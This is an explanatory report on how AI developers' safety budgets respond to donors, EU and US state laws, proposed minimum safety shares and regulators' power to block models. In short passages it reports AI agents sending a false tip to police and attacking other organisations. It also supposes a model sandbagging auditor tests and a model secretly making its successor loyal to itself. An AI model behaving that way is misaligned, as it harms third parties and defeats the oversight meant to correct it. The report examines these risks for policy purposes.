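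Donors who fund outside researchers have no say over the developer's own budget. The researchers can't make a company fix what they find, and they often need its permission to study unreleased models. OpenAI has given some of them closer access. In November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models.

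Outside work could also replace work the developer would have done itself, which is the fungibility problem again. Suppose a donor pays $10 million for a new test of whether models deceive their users, and a developer would otherwise have spent $4 million on a similar one. If the developer uses the free test and spends its $4 million on products, total safety spending rises by only $6 million, and the developer's own safety budget falls by $4 million. But if the test exposes a fault that costs the developer $15 million to fix, its safety budget is $11 million higher than it would have been without the donor's test.

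People are harder to replace than money, so a grant used to hire an experienced researcher away from a developer moves safety work out of the company without adding any. A grant used to train a newcomer adds to the total, and the developer may later hire that person. Paul Christiano has worked at both a developer and a nonprofit, leading alignment research at OpenAI and founding the Alignment Research Center.

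No published study appears to have measured which of these effects is larger. Measuring this would require comparable safety budgets from several developers over several years, and Anthropic's estimate covers only computing power for one week in July.

One case outside safety research suggests a real risk that foundation money will replace company spending. In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a programme to help American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute as companies, according to Not For Private Gain, which worries that the Foundation is paying for things OpenAI would have bought itself. The case doesn't prove this, because OpenAI might have contributed nothing without the Foundation.

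The risk that OpenAI cuts its own safety budget in response to grants is greater with the OpenAI Foundation than with an independent donor, because mostly the same people run both organisations. The Foundation is also one of the few donors rich enough to make a difference. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, about half a percent of the value of its stake in OpenAI. At the 5 percent that US law requires of private foundations, it would spend about $10 billion a year. Only part of its giving concerns AI risk, mainly through its AI resilience programme, and the rest goes to causes such as curing diseases. To make its grants add to OpenAI's safety work, the Foundation could use its control of the company's board to insist that OpenAI not cut its own safety budget.

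## What do AI laws now require developers to spend?

Laws bind even developers rich enough to turn down investors and donors, but no major AI law in Europe or the United States yet sets an amount or share that a developer must spend on safety. The European Union comes closest, with a code that calls for "appropriate" resources. California, New York and Illinois require plans and reports, which usually cost little to produce.

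| Text | What developers must do | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce large-scale risks, report incidents, keep models secure | Binding, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Provide "appropriate" staff, money and computing power for managing risk | Voluntary, but a recognised way to comply with the Act |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it, report incidents | Binding since January 2026 |
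| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, with more detail and faster reports | Binding from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, plus independent audits | Audits compulsory from 2028 |
| White House accord | Follow safety protocols and monitor their own progress | Voluntary |

### What counts as "appropriate" in Europe

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for developers' staff, a company normally has these duties if it used at least 10^25 computing operations to train a model it offers in the EU. It must then assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as a biological attack or a loss of human control over a model. The Act leaves the company to work out what that costs.

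The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is the safety chapter of a code for general-purpose AI (GPAI) that independent experts drafted. Its Measure 8.2 requires a company's top management to oversee the allocation of resources "that are appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models". These resources include people, money, information and computing power. The code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk.

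The required amount therefore rises with the danger, which a fixed sum would not do. A budget of $50 million might be enough this year but too small next year, when the company has a more capable model. But the company is the first to judge how dangerous its model is and how much it needs to spend. To challenge that judgement, the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces these rules, would have to understand the model nearly as well as the company does.

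The code is more specific about testing. Evaluators must have "adequate compute budgets", including enough to run long tests and repeat them, as well as engineers who can fix bugs that make a model look weaker than it is. The code gives no figure for these resources, but it suggests at least 20 business days for most kinds of test. The AI Office could easily show that a company gave its testers only five days, but would find it much harder to show that they had too few chips. Companies therefore have a reason to allow the suggested time, which outsiders can check, and economise on the rest.

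Companies must also hire independent evaluators and give them adequate resources. They can skip this step if the new model is no more dangerous than one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified.

### Who has to follow the code

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 companies that have signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign.

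Meta still has to obey the AI Act, but it must find another way to show that it does. Kodama and Chen note that companies in this position may face more requests for information and for access to their models. Signing the code is voluntary, but Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Even for signatories, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to the code's statement of objectives, which the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces.

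The difference between the Act and the code could affect spending on outside tests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, describes the use of external experts as an obligation under the Act. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, finds that the Act's text does not require third-party evaluations. If CSIS is right, Meta could argue that it has no duty to pay for them.

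### Plans, reports and audits in the American states

California's SB 53 replaced the much stricter SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed. Its main duties apply to companies that have used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess catastrophic risks and protect their models from theft. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incidents pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

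If this work takes 20 people who each cost $500,000 a year, the company spends $10 million a year on it. That is real safety spending if they find risks nobody had noticed, but mostly paperwork if they rewrite reports the company already had.

New York's RAISE Act is similar, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and requires a more detailed framework. Illinois goes further and requires independent audits. According to CSIS, legislators in California and New York also considered requiring audits but dropped the idea, in New York after fierce opposition. California only requires developers to disclose whether they use outside auditors.

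The fee for an audit will probably be small compared with a frontier developer's budget. Audits could have a larger effect by exposing work that a company promised but never funded. But an auditor who checks a company against its own framework can do little about a framework that promises very little, and companies have until 2028 to make their promises vaguer.

CSIS also found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that match existing industry practice became law. These laws probably change little at the leading developers, which were publishing safety frameworks before anyone required it. They could do more at a company that had lagged behind, and they make it harder for any company to stop publishing them.

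The Trump administration wants Congress to replace the state laws with a single, less burdensome federal law, and in December 2025 it created a task force to challenge the state laws in court. A developer that expects a state's rules to disappear has less reason to hire people to comply with them.

### A 308-word accord

The federal government has so far preferred promises from developers to legal requirements. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House, agreeing to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their progress. The accord is voluntary and only 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*.

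A developer could meet these terms by renaming an existing team. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law". Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said the voluntary commitments companies made under President Biden at least had specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports.

The administration still makes demands. Soon after the signing, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The White House responded that reporting such incidents to the government and fixing them was "not optional", but it has not explained how it will check whether companies keep to the accord.

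### How a framework can raise spending without naming a sum

The state laws and the EU code all rely on safety frameworks. A framework can increase a safety budget in four steps:

1. The developer writes down what it will do when a model reaches a certain level of danger, or before each release.
2. It publishes the document, so staff, journalists and regulators know what it promised.
3. The law makes the promise binding. In California, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined.
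4. A new model triggers the promise. The safety team can now ask for chips and staff on the grounds that the company would otherwise break the law.

Suppose a developer's framework commits it to four weeks of testing for every new model, at $5 million per model. If the developer releases two models this year and six next year, its testing bill will rise from $10 million to $30 million, although no regulator ordered it to spend another $20 million.

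The developer can avoid the increase by rewriting its framework. For example, it might promise to test only models that its managers consider "significantly more capable" than the last one. If they decide that two of the six qualify, the cost falls back to $10 million and the developer is still following its framework. Under SB 53, the developer would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. That might embarrass the company, but it wouldn't need the state's approval for the change.

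The EU code makes it harder for a developer to weaken its safety framework. A signatory must keep its framework "at least state-of-the-art", explain every change and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. A company that weakened its framework alone could fall visibly behind its competitors. If several leading developers cut the same test together, the AI Office would have more trouble showing that any of them had fallen behind, especially because the code defines best practice by what developers accept.

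Making promises binding can also discourage developers from making them. In California, a developer that carries out nine tests has broken the law if it promised ten, but not if it promised five. Its lawyers will therefore prefer to promise five, and when money is short the safety team may get funding for only five.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023 and sets out the safeguards it intends to have as its models become more dangerous. The policy had included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

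The old pledge gave Anthropic a financial reason to pay for safeguards. Suppose a pause would cost $500 million and adequate safeguards would cost $200 million. If the company had to pause without the safeguards, it would pay for them. Under the new policy, it could avoid both costs if a competitor was close behind. The leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so that exception could apply much of the time.

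SB 53 took effect less than eight weeks before Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, but the law may not have made the policy's pledge riskier. In December 2025, Anthropic had published a separate framework to comply with SB 53, and it treated the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. California might therefore have been unable to fine Anthropic for breaking the pledge even before the rewrite. A company can avoid having to weaken its legal framework by keeping its most expensive promises in another document.

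The EU code looks like a bigger obstacle. Signatories commit to deciding whether to go ahead with a model based on whether its risks are acceptable, which is hard to reconcile with an exception for close competitors. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the Commission could not enforce the rules until six months after the rewrite.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether its safety budget fell as a result, because the company has published no comparable figures from before and after. In November it decided to delay a training run and move more than 100 people to safety work, which suggests that it will still make some sacrifices for safety without the pledge. But outsiders now have less to hold it to if it stops doing so.

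### Fines and budgets

The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the EU can also restrict access to the European market, which could cost a developer far more than the fine. The American states set fixed maximums, which are $1 million per violation in California and, in New York, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

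Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, so the largest EU fine it could face in 2026 is about $138 million. That is about one week of its 2025 computing spending, which totaled $7.3 billion. It is also much less than the $360 million or so that Anthropic may have spent on safety compute in the first half of 2026, according to the rough estimate given earlier.

The maximum fine rises quickly as Anthropic grows. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, and 3 percent of that alone is almost $1 billion. If Anthropic could save $300 million by cutting safety work that the AI Act requires, even a certain fine of $138 million would not deter it, but a $1 billion fine would if it thought the chance of paying was more than 30 percent. The Commission must also keep fines in proportion to the offence, so few developers will expect the maximum.

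California's fine is too small to work this way. Anthropic spent an average of about $49 million a day on compute in the first half of 2026, so even 50 violations, at $1 million each, would cost it about as much as one day of compute.

SB 53 may have more effect through a company's employees. Kodama and Chen write that a developer may not retaliate against staff in California who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, including a breach of the company's own framework. In 2024, employees leaving OpenAI could lose their shares for criticising the company. A safety researcher who can report a broken promise to the state attorney general has a better chance of winning an argument over chips for safety work, whatever the size of the fine.

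### The Commission starts asking questions

The Commission's power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in Europe. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data. Developers of some of the most advanced models received a separate set of questions on safety, covering security, testing by outsiders and the monitoring of models after release. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine.

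*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered them insufficient. Every company had answered the first requests by early November, according to *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* (Diário de Notícias). On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about their agents' attacks on other organisations, asking how many incidents had happened, which models caused them and how the companies had changed their practices.

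ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen explained the second round of questions to Portuguese journalists by saying that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. If she is right, some of those companies were probably spending too little on monitoring. None of the reported questions is about how much a company spends on safety, although Measure 8.2 would give the Commission a good reason to ask.

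Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations could follow. By early December, the Commission had not announced any fines. American authorities have also begun inquiries, including one by the FTC into the dangers AI may pose to consumers.

There is little sign yet that the requests have changed any developer's budget. OpenAI announced its pause and expanded monitoring in August, before the first requests went out, although it had long known when enforcement would begin. Anthropic announced its delay three weeks after receiving the November questions. The questions may have added to the pressure on the company, but Amodei described the delay as a precaution.

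The Commission may also have trouble punishing developers for poor containment during tests, where the summer's attacks began. Constantin reports that lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers internal testing. The code covers development before release, but it is voluntary. If the lawyers are right, a developer could spend too little on containing its test models without breaking the Act, as long as it hadn't put them on the market. SB 53 has a smaller gap because its risk summaries cover internal use.

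An open letter to EU leaders in November, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), asked that the Commission use its full powers, including fines. Its signatories noted that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those claims independently, including claims about how developers use their computing power.

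## Could a government set a minimum share for safety?

Governments make banks hold minimum amounts of capital, and since 2023 researchers have proposed a minimum share for AI developers' safety spending. The best-known figure comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. The paper came out in October 2023, and *Science* published it in May 2024.

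### Why a third?

Bengio and colleagues chose a third because the stakes are high and because that share would be comparable to what companies and funders spend on making AI more capable. They also cited estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety. But they didn't calculate how much safety research would be enough, so their argument supports a large increase better than it supports a third in particular. A third is also only loosely comparable to spending on capabilities, since safety would get half as much if the rest of a research budget went to capabilities.

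Their definition of safety work is also broad. It covers interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities and defences against AI-enabled attacks, as well as methods for reducing bias and reflecting the values of the many populations that AI will affect. A developer could reach a third more easily under this definition than under one limited to preventing catastrophes.

Scientists from China and the West made a narrower request the same month, after meeting near Oxford. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), they asked leading developers to commit at least a third of their AI research and development spending to safety, and governments to fund academic and nonprofit research in at least the same proportion. Both documents were appeals, not draft laws. Yann LeCun, another prominent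 AI researcher, argued that current risks did not call for such urgent measures, according to VentureBeat.

A third of Anthropic's compute spending on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 would be roughly $2 billion, more than five times the rough estimate of its safety compute given earlier.

### What relabelling does to a floor

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 5 for safety, and a new law requires 25. The developer has to report another 20 units. If it relabels 10 units of existing work, such as training its models to follow instructions, it needs only 10 units of new safety work.

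| Existing work relabelled | New safety work | Actual safety total | Reported safety total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| 5 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| 20 | 0 | 5 | 25 |

With 10 units relabelled, the regulator sees safety work grow fivefold when it has only tripled. The law is still useful, but it has achieved only half of the intended increase.

The regulator could raise the floor to 35 to allow for 10 units of relabelling. That would be unfair to a competitor that reports honestly, which would have to do 35 units of real safety work. The first developer might also respond by relabelling 20 units instead of 10.

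A precise legal definition of safety work would help, but a regulator would struggle to apply it to research that improves both safety and capabilities.

### Floors of 70 and 25 percent

The most detailed proposal for a minimum share is meant to avoid the need for such a definition. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that the US government require frontier developers to use perhaps 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research. That would leave 5 percent for capability research. The group developed the ideas in about a week and calls them tentative.

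The main purpose of the two floors is to slow capability research. The customer floor alone would do that, and it would let companies keep earning money. The safety floor makes sure some of the freed chips go to safety, which the cap on capability research described earlier would not guarantee.

The AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits would be worthwhile once AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. Until then, it wants the government and companies to try a minimum safety share of roughly 5 to 20 percent.

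A floor of 25 percent of all compute can be stricter than the third of research and development that Bengio and colleagues asked for. If a developer uses 50 of its 100 units of compute for research, a one-third share would require about 17 units for safety and leave 33 for capability research. Under the two floors, the developer would have to use 25 units for safety and could use only 5 for capabilities. Any law would need to state clearly how to calculate the percentage, which OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent failed to do.

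Applied to Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026, the floors would have produced roughly this split:

| Use of compute | Actual spending | Under the two floors |
|---|---|---|
| Outside customers, including free users | At most $3.0 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Safety research | Perhaps $0.4 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Everything else | At least $5.6 billion | $0.4 billion |

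Anthropic could probably find customers for many of the extra chips, but it would have to give up most of its capability research.

### Publication instead of a definition

Under the AI Futures Project's plan, auditors would check that the developer had published each experiment, and wouldn't have to decide whether it counted as safety research. A developer that used its safety allocation for capability research would pay the whole cost of work that also benefited its competitors.

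Suppose an experiment costs $1 million in compute and produces a better training method. The method is worth $3 million to the developer if it stays secret, but only $600,000 if every competitor can use it too. Under a minimum share with no publication requirement, the developer would relabel the experiment as safety research. If it had to publish the method, it would lose $400,000 and would do better to choose a different experiment.

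The group would introduce the rule gradually. The floor would start at around 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if developers used all of it for capabilities. Developers would publish the results of every job and nearly all of the code, except parts the auditors had agreed to keep secret, such as code that reveals a model's design. Once the rules seemed to be producing safety research without much progress in capabilities, the government would raise the floor to perhaps 25 percent.

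The auditors would work inside the companies with about as much access as a trusted employee. They would need to check several things:

- The chips that a company reports as serving customers really do serve outside customers.
- The company doesn't use customers to get around the limit on research. It could, for example, pay another firm to generate training data with its model and then buy the data back. The plan would ban developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on what their customers type.
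- Published safety results match the company's full internal records.
- Anything the company withholds qualifies for an exception, and any advance in capabilities appears in the published work.

Auditors would also test unreleased models, so the government could adjust the floors if capabilities grew faster than it intended. A company might train a model to do badly on those tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks and having AI systems review the company's research records.

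Current auditors have much less access. Planned Obsolescence, a blog post by an employee of the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how METR assessed the risk of several leading developers losing control of their models. METR had to justify each question in advance, and the companies' lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers. A friend of the employee compared this to inspecting a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked. Publishing the research would let many more experts, including researchers at competing companies, look for problems.

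### What publication costs

Having to publish safety research could make it less useful. A test of whether a developer's newest model hides its intentions is most informative if researchers run it on that model, with the code the company uses. If they have to publish the code, the company may give them an older model or a simplified copy, and the results may not apply to the newest model. Allowing more exceptions to the publication requirement would reduce this problem but would also make it easier for the company to hide capability research. The AI Futures Project is unsure which exceptions to allow, which is one reason it wants a trial.

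Some safety work can't be public, because a company that published how it detects intruders or blocks requests for weapons would help the people it was trying to stop. If only published research counts towards the 25 percent floor, a developer short of chips might cut its monitoring to meet it. Holmstrom and Milgrom described this problem with rewarding only the work that is easy to count.

Requiring publication also fails to deter relabelling when the method is already well known. Every large developer knows how to train a model to follow instructions, so a company could use its safety allocation to train its next commercial model, publish the familiar method and keep the trained model for itself. To prevent this, the rule would have to require the company to publish the trained model too, or exclude such training altogether. If the rule excluded it, somebody would again have to judge what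 counts as safety research.

The AI Futures Project considers another approach competitive with its own. Developers could keep their safety research private, while auditors checked that it was safety research and estimated how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its models. The government would adjust the minimum according to those gains. This would protect useful secrets but rely much more on the auditors' judgement.

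### Gan's model of who should give up the chips

The AI Futures Project would take nearly all the chips for its safety floor from capability research. Gan uses a model to test when that is better than taking them from customers.

The model covers an imagined 18-month period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts at almost everything. The developer starts by using 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for serving customers. Gan assumes that if it keeps those shares, there is a 75 percent chance that humanity permanently loses control of AI during the period, a figure taken from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project.

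Safety research in the model builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. The speed of learning, compared with its speed at the starting share, is:

½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5 percent)

Half of the learning needs no special compute, because the developer learns from watching its models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so each extra chip adds less than the one before. Raising safety from 5 to 10 percent of compute speeds up learning by about a fifth. Raising it from 5 percent to the 25 percent that the AI Futures Project suggests would take five times as much safety compute but make learning only about 1.6 times as fast.

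Gan then supposes that a regulator is willing to let customers lose 11.5 percent of the service they would have received in those 18 months, or about two months' worth. If capability research keeps its 50 percent, this allows a constant safety share of 14.8 percent, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent.

For the same loss to customers, safety work reduces risk more if most of it comes early. In the best schedule that Gan found without slowing research, safety starts with more than a third of all compute and falls back to 5 percent about halfway through the growth in capability. This schedule lowers the risk to 51 percent. Knowledge gained early protects against more of the future danger, and customers lose less at the start because the developer has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them.

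This suggests a problem with any fixed percentage, since the constant share leaves the risk almost 7 percentage points higher for the same cost. The result also seems to conflict with the AI Futures Project's plan to start low and raise the floor later, but Gan assumes that a regulator can enforce any share from the first day, while the plan starts low to give auditors time to learn how. The two are compatible if the trial finishes before AI can automate software engineering.

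### The 63.5 percent threshold

In Gan's model, moving chips from capability research to safety slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of danger. A unit of compute moved to safety therefore removes 25 percent more danger if it comes from research than from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models, and for the chips that research will free up once the 18 months of progress are complete.

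The cost of that wait depends on how much of the developer's compute customers could use afterwards. Gan compares two extremes:

| Share of compute customers can use afterwards | Danger removed per unit of lost service, chips from customers | Danger removed per unit of lost service, chips from research | Better source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

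The two sources are equally good at 63.5 percent. Above that, a delay hurts customers so much that they would be better off giving up some service now. Below it, capability research should give up chips too. The 64 percent mentioned earlier is a separate figure, research's share of compute today.

The threshold depends heavily on assumptions that nobody has measured. Gan assumes that the value of service to customers grows with the square root of its quantity. If the value levels off faster, the threshold can rise to 240 percent, so research should always give up chips. If it levels off more slowly, the threshold can fall to 43 percent, and customers should give up chips even if they could use no more chips afterwards. The threshold also rises when the regulator asks for a larger sacrifice, because customers with little service left suffer more from each further cut. It passes 100 percent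 if the sacrifice triples.

The fall from 75 to 51 percent depends on uncertain assumptions about the starting risk and the productivity of safety research. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead, the same kind of schedule reduces it to 14 percent. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, again using the AI Futures Project's guesses. If safety research is only a quarter as productive and nothing else about the danger changes, the risk starts at 98 percent and a constant safety share of 14.5 percent lowers it only to about 97 percent.

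The paper is an unreviewed preprint. It models a single developer that obeys the regulator perfectly and has no interests of its own, and it accounts for competitors only by limiting any delay to 12 months. It can help identify what a good floor would depend on, but not what percentage a government should choose.

### Would more chips make AI safer?

A developer could meet a minimum share and still learn nothing useful, because the rule only requires it to use compute. Bengio and colleagues warn that some safety problems may need breakthroughs, and that training bigger models will not solve them.

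A floor can also leave an obvious danger in place. Suppose a developer catches its model secretly trying to make the next model loyal to it instead of the developer. The developer should stop using the model until it fixes the problem, but it could keep running the model and still meet a 25 percent floor. The AI Futures Project also points out that fixed shares slow progress mostly at lower capability levels, when extra time is less valuable. For these reasons, it would eventually prefer a limit on each company's total risk.

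The paper's argument for floors is that they are easier to enforce. An auditor can count chips, but a risk estimate depends on an assessor's judgement, and bias in that judgement is hard to prove. A government could also combine a floor with required safety tests, so that developers had to achieve certain results as well as spend the money.

Developers might also run out of good safety projects. If a company gave the same safety researchers five times as much compute, they might not have better ideas for using it. Anthropic has cautioned that some safety research depends more on expertise than on compute, which supports this worry. But OpenAI's Superalignment team repeatedly asked for chips that it didn't get, so at least one large developer had more safety projects than it was willing to supply with chips.

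The AI Futures Project would let companies donate compute to outside safety nonprofits, which could use chips that a company's own researchers didn't need. The shortage of researchers might also ease by the time a 25 percent floor applied, because AI able to do all of a company's programming could run many more experiments. Researchers would still have to decide which experiments were worth running and whether to trust the results.

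### Safety research that speeds up capabilities

Safety research can make models more capable even when a developer reports it honestly. The AI Futures Project assumes that using 25 percent of compute for safety would advance capabilities as much as using another 5 percent for capability research. Its two minimum shares would leave 5 percent of compute for capability research in the developer's accounts, but capabilities would advance as if that figure were 10 percent.

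Gan tests the same rate of spillover, with each unit of safety work advancing capabilities one fifth as much as a unit of capability research. With this spillover, a safety floor slows progress less and customers get better models sooner, so a regulator who knew about it could require more safety work. In the main version of the model, a regulator who chooses a constant share without knowing about the spillover leaves the risk up to 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary. Not knowing how productive safety research is makes almost no difference to the best choice.

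If that result holds outside the model, auditors should prioritize measuring how much safety work speeds up capabilities. Publishing the safety work would help them, since outside researchers could see which results developers later used in their products. But it would also give those results to every competitor, so capabilities might advance faster across the industry.

### Rivals abroad

An American minimum share wouldn't bind Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is 4 to 8 months behind, but that it would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods.

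The two floors could use up all of that time. In Gan's model, cutting capability research from 50 to 5 percent of compute would delay the end of the 18-month period by about 15 months. If safety work added the equivalent of another 5 percent, the delay would be about 10 months. This rough calculation suggests that the United States could keep floors this strict only for a limited time unless China slowed down too.

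The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. It also argues that going faster may not preserve the lead, because American companies can't yet protect their models from theft by a foreign government. If China could steal a powerful model soon after an American company built it, a slower company that improved its security might end up further ahead of China. This is plausible, but a safety floor wouldn't guarantee better security, since spending on published research doesn't make a company's computers harder to break into.

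Publication creates another risk, because Chinese developers could read the research too. Planned Obsolescence acknowledges that making all AI research public would eliminate a large part of the United States' lead. The AI Futures Project recommends publishing all research only as part of an international agreement. Under an American minimum share for safety, it would publish only safety research.

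An agreement with China would answer much of this objection. Scientists from both countries signed the 2023 statement, including Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, but they couldn't commit their governments. Axios' *First look*, a report on the AI Futures Project's earlier plan for an international slowdown, lists some obstacles: tensions with China, a gridlocked Congress and a Trump administration that had only recently come round to the idea of AI safety.

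### Would a floor protect the largest companies?

Companies responded to early calls for regulation by complaining of high compliance costs, according to Carrier Management (2023). In the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), one of the scientists behind the one-third proposal calls the claim that regulation stifles innovation "ridiculous" and says that sandwich shops face more rules than AI companies. That may be a fair answer for a company worth $2 trillion, but a smaller competitor has more reason to worry about compliance costs.

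A minimum percentage may be unfair even though a company with less compute has to spend less, because some costs don't shrink with the company. If auditors, lawyers and the staff who prepare research for publication cost $20 million a year, that is 0.2 percent of a $10 billion compute budget and 4 percent of a $500 million one.

Strict floors would also make it harder to catch up with the leader. Suppose the leader has 1,000 units of compute and uses 450 for capability research, while a challenger has 200 units and uses 160 for it. The challenger does more than a third as much capability research as the leader. If both must limit capability research to 5 percent of their compute, the leader can use 50 units and the challenger 10, a fifth as much. A new company with few customers would also struggle to use 70 percent of its chips to serve them.

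The government could exempt smaller developers, as California does with its revenue threshold. Bengio and colleagues want the closest scrutiny for the few most powerful systems and little bureaucracy for small, predictable models. An exemption would let a challenger grow, but one that was catching up quickly could be training very capable models with no required minimum for safety spending. If the exemption depended on how much compute a company uses instead of its revenue, the rule would cover such a company sooner.

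In return, publication would let smaller companies use the leaders' safety research for free, including methods they couldn't afford to develop for testing and monitoring models. How much they gained would depend on whether the leaders published work on their newest models or got permission to keep the most useful parts secret.

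## Could a government approve or block individual projects?

A government can influence a developer's safety budget without setting the total by ruling on individual projects. It could decide which safety projects the developer may carry out, or block a model until the developer has done more safety work. No government appears to have the power to approve safety projects, but some can keep a model off the market. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to take its two newest models offline for more than two weeks.

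### Choosing a developer's safety projects

Some outsiders have a little influence over which safety projects go ahead. Donors pick the research they pay for, and the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can approve some company actions. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to set up teams to work on "shared government priorities." Officials can presumably suggest topics for those teams, but Anthropic didn't offer them a right to reject projects.

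A right of approval could easily reduce safety work. A team that completes an experiment every two weeks can do 26 a year. If each experiment depends on the last one's results and officials take two weeks to approve it, the team can do only 13, and the developer will probably use the idle chips for something else. Approval makes more sense as part of a minimum spending requirement. The developer could run any safety project, but only approved ones would count towards the minimum, which would make it harder to relabel other work as safety.

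### How blocking a model moves money

Suppose a regulator blocks a new model until the developer shows that criminals can't easily use it to break into computer networks. The model would earn $100 million a day on top of what the developer's older models bring in. Extra safety work that ends the block ten days sooner is worth up to $1 billion to the developer. It is worth less if some customers would wait and buy the model once the block ends.

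The developer will judge each piece of extra work separately:

| Extra safety work | Cost | Days saved | Earnings saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 50 engineers to the problem | $50 million | 6 | $600 million |
| Rent chips to run tests around the clock | $150 million | 3 | $300 million |
| Hire outside experts to attack the model | $120 million | 1 | $100 million |

Together these would cost $320 million and save $1 billion. But the outside experts would cost more than the one day they would save is worth, so the developer leaves them out and spends $200 million. Even so, the block is a much stronger incentive than a small fine, because each day costs the developer 100 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

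A developer that expects a regulator to block a launch may do the safety work beforehand. If it sees a 50 percent chance of a 20-day block, it could justify spending up to $1 billion before the launch on work that removes that risk. The regulator might then never use its power, and outsiders could wrongly conclude that the power had no effect.

The money won't always go to safety, because the developer will pay for whatever ends the block most cheaply. If $5 million of lobbying would end the block, the safety team may get nothing. A block of fixed length gives the developer no reason to spend more on safety, since safety work won't shorten it. And if the 50 engineers come from another safety team, moving them doesn't increase total safety spending.

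### Powers that governments already have

The European Union can restrict access to its market under Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can first evaluate the model and open talks with the developer. If the developer offers to add safeguards, the Commission can make that offer binding. For example, a developer might agree to pay for better monitoring to keep its model on sale.

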